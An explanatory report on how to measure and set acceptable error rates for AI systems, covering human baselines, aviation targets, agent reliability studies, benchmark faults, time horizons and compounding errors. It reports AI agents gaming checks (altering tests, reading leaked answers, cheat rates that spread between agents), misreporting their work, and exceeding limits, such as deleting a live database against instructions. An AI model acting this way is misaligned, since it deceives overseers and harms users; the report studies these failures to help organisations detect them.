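Averages can also hide harm to one group. Suppose doctors err on 1% of patients both with and without a rare condition, while a machine errs on 5.5% of the tenth who have it and 0.5% of the rest. Both average 1%, but the machine is far worse for patients with the condition. People's errors fall unevenly too. In the Swiss hospitals, Marx and colleagues found diagnostic errors in 20.9% of patients with several active conditions and 8.8% of the others. Avery found a higher risk of prescribing errors for patients under 15 or over 64. A fair comparison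 therefore compares the machine with people within each group. This is stricter than comparing averages, but it doesn't require the machine to be better than people.

The people who save money may also not be the ones harmed by the errors. The shop keeps the $5 it saves on each refund decision, while a customer who is wrongly refused loses $40. If the shop counts only its own losses, L is too small and the limit is too high. Even with the right L, customers can object to bearing extra errors so that the shop can save money. Dropping the allowance c/L would meet that objection, but it would lower the limit for refunds to 2%, the same as for employees, and an error rate of one in ten would then be too high.

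Finally, people may expect more of machines. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways even though the company reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

If public distrust after a few shocking errors can shut down a service that is safer than people, the lost benefit should count as part of the harm from those errors. This is one reason Banerjee and colleagues include reputation among the risks. However, demanding near perfection also does harm. Suppose a health service writes 100,000 prescriptions a year, its doctors err on 1% of them, and a machine would make the same kinds of errors on 0.5%. Each year the service waits for a machine ten times better than its doctors, it makes 500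 errors that it could have avoided. Public expectations are therefore a good reason to introduce a system slowly and explain its limits, but a weak reason to keep using a worse alternative.

### What engineers' targets rest on

Aviation has the best-known strict target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, includes this target in a scale where more severe failures must be less probable.

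| Severity | What it can involve | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

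The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that system faults should cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

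The target therefore applies to each way an aircraft can fail catastrophically, and the limit for all of them together was 100 times higher. The target began as an estimate of how safe flying already was, much as the break-even rule starts from the human baseline. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed using them have proved acceptably safe in service.

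The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers therefore rely on backups. If two systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both, so the FAA expects engineers to look for shared causes such as a fire, a design error or a maintenance mistake.

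This reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. Two copies of the same model are poor backups for each other because they are likely to misread the same document in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues add that standard failure rates require a clear definition of failure and a known range of conditions. An agent may get the right result by breaking a rule, and it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody foresaw.

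Other industries also set stricter targets for more dangerous failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, has four levels, and Rabanser and colleagues put the strictest at a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. For equipment that rarely has to act, the standard itself sets that level at one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 each time the equipment is needed. A failure rate per use is closer to an error rate per decision than a rate per flight hour is, but this equipment usually has one narrow job, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high.

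In *New Paper*, a post about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI agents need three to five "nines" of accuracy, meaning 99.9% to 99.999%, to do high-stakes work autonomously. That allows between one error in 1,000 and one in 100,000, so an agent that is wrong one time in ten makes at least 100 times too many errors. The researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach such accuracy.

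The three researchers present the figure as their view and don't derive it from the harm errors cause or from how often people err. They were answering the objection that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. They estimate that this becomes true at three to five nines, even if nobody can predict which cases the agent will get wrong. An agent that makes more errors might still be acceptable if its errors were mild, or if it could recognise the cases it was likely to get wrong.

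A general requirement of 99.9% accuracy is too strict for some decisions and about right for others. The Swiss doctors made a diagnostic error in 15% of patients. If a hospital with that error rate required 99.9% accuracy, it would have to reject a system that was wrong in only 1% of patients, even if the system's errors were no worse than the doctors'. Fingerprint examiners have a false positive rate of 0.1% when declaring a match, so the same requirement there would only mean that the machine must do as well as people.

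## Measuring how often a system will be wrong in use

To learn how often an AI system will be wrong in use, an organisation has to test it on a random sample of its own cases, run each case several times, and check that its answer key is right. Published scores are a poor substitute. Some are much too high because the test cases were easy or the answers had leaked, and others are too low because many test questions were faulty.

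### Planning the test

The bank first has to define a wrong decision, and it should do so before it sees any results. It could count decisions that turn out badly, such as loans that customers don't repay, but it wouldn't know whether the customers it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could grant a small random share of the loans that the system would refuse, and accept some losses. Otherwise, it has to count the decisions that experienced loan officers would reverse. Two officers should then judge each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

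The definition also determines how strict the test is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents do freelance projects such as architecture and animation. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out and 15.8% in a later update. Agents would presumably do far better if the judges checked only that the files opened and covered the brief. Client acceptance is the right standard for work that goes straight to a client but too strict for a draft that an employee will finish.

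The test cases should be a random sample of recent applications, including those with missing payslips and contradictory figures. Suppose 80% of the bank's applications are simple, and the system is wrong on 2% of those and 42% of the complicated ones. Its overall error rate is 10%. A test on simple applications alone would give 2%. At a branch where half the applications were complicated, the rate would be 22%. The bank therefore needs a separate error rate for each important group of cases and customers.

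If the system gets 20 of 200 applications wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 6% and 15%. The shop in the earlier example could tolerate 14.5% on refunds, so this range is too wide to show whether the system is accurate enough. Measuring rare, serious errors takes far larger samples. Running each application five times produces 1,000 results but narrows the range only a little, because the results still come from only 200 applications.

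The repeats do show whether the same customer would get the same answer twice. The bank should also reword some applications without changing the facts, for instance by turning "€2,400 a month after tax" into "take-home pay 2.4k". It should record the system's confidence in each decision and how much harm each error would have done. The bank can do all this without putting customers at risk by running the system in the background while officers keep making the decisions.

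### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues followed many of these steps with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One was GAIA, from which it took 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. An answer counts as correct if it matches the stored one. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent does customer service for an imaginary airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. A task counts as a success if the airline's database ends up as it should.

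The researchers ran each task five times. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that had a 20% chance of a fault at each use. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model then read the record of the agent's actions, looked for broken rules and rated the harm. The researchers used these results to calculate twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

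| Group | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | On any given task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | It uses the same kinds of action on every run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Its cost and running time vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | It is about as accurate when tools fail |
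| Robustness | Environment | It is about as accurate when data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | It is about as accurate when the instructions are in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches the share of tasks it gets right |
| Predictability | Discrimination | It is more confident when right than when wrong |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is close to 100% on successes and 0% on failures |
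| Safety | Compliance | It rarely breaks a rule |
| Safety | Harm | The breaches that do happen are mild |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### How the consistency score works

The outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. If the agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, the task scores 1. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

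Two loan systems can have the same 10% error rate but different consistency. If one makes the same mistakes on every run, such as refusing the same good customers, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 10% chance of getting any application wrong on each run, p is 0.9 and its consistency is about 0.64. With the first system, the bank can look for what the misjudged applications have in common and send similar ones to an officer. The second system's errors have no such pattern, but the bank can run it three times on each application and take the majority decision, which would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the errors were independent. A majority vote wouldn't remove any of the first system's errors, because they repeat on every run.

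An early version of the study miscalculated this measure. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website the researchers maintain, the old formula overstated how much the runs varied and gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. An agent that succeeded at a task four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The early consistency figures, which still circulate, are therefore too low.

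### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. The researchers group results with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract that average from 1.

Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

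In this invented example, two systems each decide ten loan applications and get nine right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the nine right decisions | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence in the wrong decision | 90% | 50% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination (a tie counts as half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.83 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for all ten decisions, so it can't help the bank find the error. System B's confidence is far too low, yet if the bank sent every decision with a confidence below 55% to an officer, the officer would see the one that was wrong. System A still gets the better Brier score. Since Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, a bank that wants to pass doubtful cases to people should look at discrimination separately.

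### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over about two years of new models. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. They added four newer models to the final version of their paper and saw the same pattern. All four were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

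Calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its overall success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, which measures how well that confidence separates the tasks the model will complete from those it will fail, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to foresee in structured tasks, and that the simulated customer's reactions in τ-bench may give the agent a clue. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeded on 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination score was 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss.

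The corrected scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 implies mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and 0.55 implies mixed results on about half or more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. That is a problem for any service that takes requests from the public, because customers word the same request differently. On τ-bench, the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

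Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is measured. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the robustness measures compare an agent only with its own normal accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker failed five tasks in six but still scored 0.80 for outcome consistency and 0.69 for reliability overall. The best overall score was 0.87. Because even a very poor agent can score 0.69, the score has little room to rise, and a high score does not show that an agent's error rate is low.

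The researchers list other limitations. Two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of work, and the researchers ran each with a single set of supporting software, which can affect the results. The AI model that judged safety can be wrong. They switched off deliberate randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. The choice of measures is partly subjective, although Rabanser and colleagues chose them before running the experiments. They also note that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in the early version continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years, though the researchers doubt it will.

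### When a score is better than the system

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 problems, each in four versions, for a total of 544 questions. Each model answered every question six times.

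The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions four times. The five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

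The 86% means that in 14% of cases, a model would make at least one mistake in 16 answers, not that 14% of answers were wrong. If mistakes were equally likely on every answer, a model that is right on 97% of answers would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

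As with the office tasks in *CoworkerBench*, the single-try figure is the figure that matters to a bank that decides each application once. But it doesn't estimate performance on ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The kinds of error may be more useful to the bank than the scores. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so the bank has reason to test scanned payslips separately from typed applications.

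A high score on general benchmarks is also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the best models scored 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements for a task. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.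 A manager who read only the final report could easily have believed it.

Epoch's test may also make the models look worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the test however good they become. The set also has only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

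Companies' own tests miss failures too. Among VentureBeat's respondents at organisations that test before release, 61% had seen a system pass and then fail customers within a 12-month period, according to Plumb. Such failures are clearly common, but the figure doesn't measure how often the tests are wrong. If each system that passes has a 2% chance of failing customers within a year, a company that releases 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one such failure.

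### When the test itself is wrong

Some of the errors a test records are caused by faults in the test itself. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 had wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. A perfect agent would score 52% if every faulty task counted against it. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks for their main results, then compared those results with results from the full set. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, and calibration improved most among the reliability measures. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not generally improve, which makes sense because an agent can give the same answer every time whether or not the key is right.

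Faults in nearly half of 50 tasks may not be unusual, as Kelly and colleagues had a similar problem with their own questions. After removing the groups that people found too hard, they checked the remaining 251 and discarded 115, mainly because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or versions that changed the problem. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed other benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked the information to judge four more.

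Faults can also raise a score. Princeton researchers found that, in their setup for GAIA, the file for each question also contained its answer and was in a folder that the agent could open. Some agents also went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. They fixed these problems before the final version, but the earlier scores had been too high for some tasks and too low for others.

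The bank can check its own test by having someone read a sample of the decisions marked wrong and a sample of those marked right. Test makers often check only the answers marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues used a second AI model to check those answers, and it classified only 3% as possibly acceptable. That check can't reveal wrong answers that the grader accepted.

### Signs of a bad measurement

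A supplier may report how often its system agrees with an expert, as if the expert were always right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly, and a reviewer attributed all their errors to the people rather than the questions. If each person's answers had served as the key, a perfect system would have seemed to be wrong about one time in ten. A system that has learned the expert's mistakes can instead seem more accurate than it is, because the two agree when both are wrong. Expert judgment is an imperfect standard in medicine too, as the Swiss specialists' frequent disagreements about diagnostic errors show.

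Another warning sign is a test set made up of clear-cut cases. Suppliers sometimes leave out cases on which experts disagree, since those have no clear answer, but customers with such cases will still apply for loans. People also find it hard to judge which cases are easy for a machine. Models correctly answered 89% of the final questions that all four human testers had solved, and 93% of those that one tester had missed.

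A score from one run can't show whether errors are random or repeated, and a score from many runs can mislead if the supplier doesn't explain how it combined the results. The same answers from Gemini 4 Carbon score 95.6% when each is counted separately, 80.5% when all 16 answers in a group have to be right, and 100% when one right answer in 16 is enough.

Finally, the system in use may not be the one the supplier tested. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank that had tested the old model would have been switched to one it had never tested. Changing a setting can matter as much. When the researchers reduced how much GPT-6.2 Astra reasons before answering, its score for getting all 16 right fell by at least 18 points. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even small changes to an agent's instructions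 can alter its behaviour. The bank should therefore record the exact model, settings and instructions with every error rate, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

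## Adding up errors over many steps in software and business work

A system that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still get most long jobs wrong, because a single uncorrected error can spoil the result. How quickly errors add up depends on how many are caught along the way and whether they share a cause. AI agents have made the most progress in software partly because programmers can test changes and undo them, which is much harder in most business work.

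### The product rule

Suppose the bank lets its system handle a whole loan application in ten steps, from reading the payslips to paying out the money. The system gets each step wrong 10% of the time, any error makes the final result wrong, and nobody corrects anything. Suppose also that an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The chance that all ten steps are right is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With n steps and an error rate of e per step, the share of jobs done right is (1 − e)ⁿ.

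| Error rate per step | 10-step jobs done right | 50-step jobs | 100-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The rule can also be used to convert an error limit for a whole task into a limit for each step. The shop in the earlier example could tolerate an error rate of 14.5% on refunds. If a refund takes ten steps, the system can get each step wrong only about 1.6% of the time.

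Real jobs rarely meet all these conditions, and error correction makes the biggest difference. If a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a 10% error rate per step falls to 1%, and 90% of applications come out right instead of 35%. Using a model that makes a tenth of the errors would have the same effect. A check that catches and repairs only half the errors still raises the share to 60%.

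The bank could instead check each application once, at the end. If an officer catches nine in ten of the wrong results, 6.5% of applications go out wrong, which is slightly better than checking every step. But she has to redo about 59 of every 100 applications, and her check comes too late if the system has already paid out the money.

Errors that share a cause are not independent, which sometimes helps the bank. Suppose one application in ten contains a blurred payslip, and the system gets every step of those applications wrong but makes no other errors. The error rate per step is still 10%, but 90% of applications come out right because the errors all fall on the same customers. A shared cause does harm when it also affects the check, for example when a second copy of the model misreads the same payslip.

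### METR's time horizon

Few real jobs come with a list of steps to count. METR, the group behind the five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the average time that hired professionals take to complete it, counting only those who succeed. The tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

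The horizon is measured in human working time. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than the person in the comparison. That person is like a new hire, so someone who knows the project well would need less time.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

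The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people shifts every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which could turn 12 hours into about 5 or 28. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

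The newest models have become harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

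### From half right to nearly always right

A bank can't use an agent that gets half of its jobs wrong, so it needs to know how much shorter the tasks must be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work this out. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard, and a constant hazard gives the same pattern as radioactive decay. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

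0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks and 25% of twenty-hour ones. This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. So an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because a mistake on either day can ruin the result.

If T is the horizon at a 50% success rate, the horizon at another success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). This factor is about 1/7 for 90% and 1/70 for 99%, so a ten-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to about 1.5 hours at 90% and 9 minutes at 99%.

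Ord found that the curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curve also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

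Later evidence counts against a constant hazard. GPT-5's ratio was only 0.18. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind after a reanalysis of METR's data found that the hazard fell during a task for every model. His paper *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaces t/T in the formula with (t/T)^k. A k of 1 gives the old model, and a lower k means more of the risk comes early. The value of k is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

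The table applies both versions to an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

| Success rate needed | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task with a falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

With a falling hazard, the agent would complete more very long tasks, including about 35% of twenty-hour tasks instead of 25%. But high reliability would be harder to achieve, because even short tasks include the risky early part.

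The 31-second figure is also unreliable. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one, and Ord reports that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which would be about ten minutes here. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

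Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the hazard fall even if agents didn't become more careful as they go, because the tasks on which an agent survives longest are mostly the easy ones. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the errors are therefore specific to particular tasks, and running the agent again wouldn't remove them.

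The time a task takes people may be a poor measure of how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds on 90% of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of thirty-minute ones. Difficulty did rise steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes.

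Ord's original model is still useful as a warning that AI systems can reliably complete only tasks far shorter than their headline time horizons, but it is too crude for a bank to use in deciding which tasks to hand over.

Results from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. Without human help, the agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company figures with an estimated 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

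The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, not a measurement by METR, so some of the 133-fold gap may come from the extrapolation. Staff may also ask for things that nobody could do, which would make agents look worse than they are. Even so, a company that wants to leave an agent alone with everyday work should expect something closer to 12 minutes than to 26.7 hours, at least until it has measured its own tasks.

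### Why software came first

Programmers had ways of catching and repairing errors long before AI agents existed. An automated test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer, such as the correct monthly payment for a loan calculator. An agent can run hundreds of these tests after each change, see which ones failed, and try again. This lowers the error rate per step in the product rule, so fewer errors accumulate.

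Software teams also keep a version history, a record of every change that lets them restore earlier versions of the code. If a faulty change gets past the tests, a programmer can often undo it in minutes. Errors therefore do less harm, so the team can tolerate more of them. This helps explain why about a third of the organisations with autonomous agents in VentureBeat's survey already let some of those agents change live software without review.

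Automatic checks also helped developers train the models. Newsroom America describes how reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use this method to train a model to choose a research direction, because nobody knows for months whether the choice was right.

However, tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is stricter and grades changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. In the comparison Anthropic published in November 2026, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. METR likewise found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it relies on automatic scoring. A team that lets agents release any change that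 passes its tests should therefore expect many working changes that its own programmers would have sent back.

Performance varies widely even within software. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's finished models. An average of the two rates would poorly predict performance on either kind of task.

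Version history also protects code better than it protects the data the code works on. In the best-known example, a Replit assistant deleted a live database in July 2025 although its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. By Lemkin's account, the assistant then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could. A company should therefore practise restoring its data before it gives an agent access, and shouldn't rely on the agent to judge what can be undone.

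Most reported mishaps are milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mainly from programmers' forums. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as harmless or easy to recover from and 3.4% as severe, which includes irreversible harm. Destructive actions, such as deletions, account for 622 of the complaints. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many jobs went well. They do show that irreversible errors happen even in programming, the field with the best tools for undoing them.

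### Agents that cheat the check

The calculation that turned a 10% error rate into 1% assumed that the check catches every kind of error equally well. That assumption fails if an agent looks for ways to pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. A programming agent might, for example, alter a test so that it always passes.

Suppose one in ten of the agent's errors is a cheat that the tests can't catch, and the tests still catch nine in ten of the others. The error rate per step after checking then rises from 1% to 1.9%, and the share of ten-step jobs done right falls from 90% to 83%. Better tests for ordinary errors could remove less than half of the remaining errors, because the rest are cheats.

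How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the figure at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of 20 models. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

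Besides altered tests, Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free disk space would have counted the job as a success.

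The percentages come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to study cheating, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat at a bank. The ranking is more useful, because a company choosing between two equally accurate models can avoid the one that cheats 20 times as often.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, so agents' errors are not independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

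Catching the cheat gave limited protection, as 34% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

A smaller test gave a very different result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, though none removed it either. Mawer blames the acceptance rules, and Vaid's agents did know that passing the visible tests was enough for their work to be accepted. Mawer tested only one product on one project, so the choice of model could still explain the difference. A team can act on both results by hiding some tests from its agents and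 removing rejected cheats from any record that other agents read.

### Business work without tests

Shops and warehouses have no equivalent of a programmer's tests, so a manager may not learn that an order was too large until weeks later, when the goods fill the storeroom.

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money, partly because the model gave discounts to customers who asked for them and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree. If so, many of the losses had a single cause, and treating them as independent errors would hide it. That December, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly run the business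 at a profit in a later phase, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

A supply chain is harder because when one agent makes a mistake, the next agent bases its decision on it. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents in the Beer Game, a simulation business schools have used for decades. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill, and share the goal of keeping the whole chain's costs low.

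In the best arrangement, AI agents had costs up to 80% lower than teams of Georgia Tech students. Long and colleagues then ran each model 30 times under identical conditions, including the same customer orders, and the costs still varied greatly.

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
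| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

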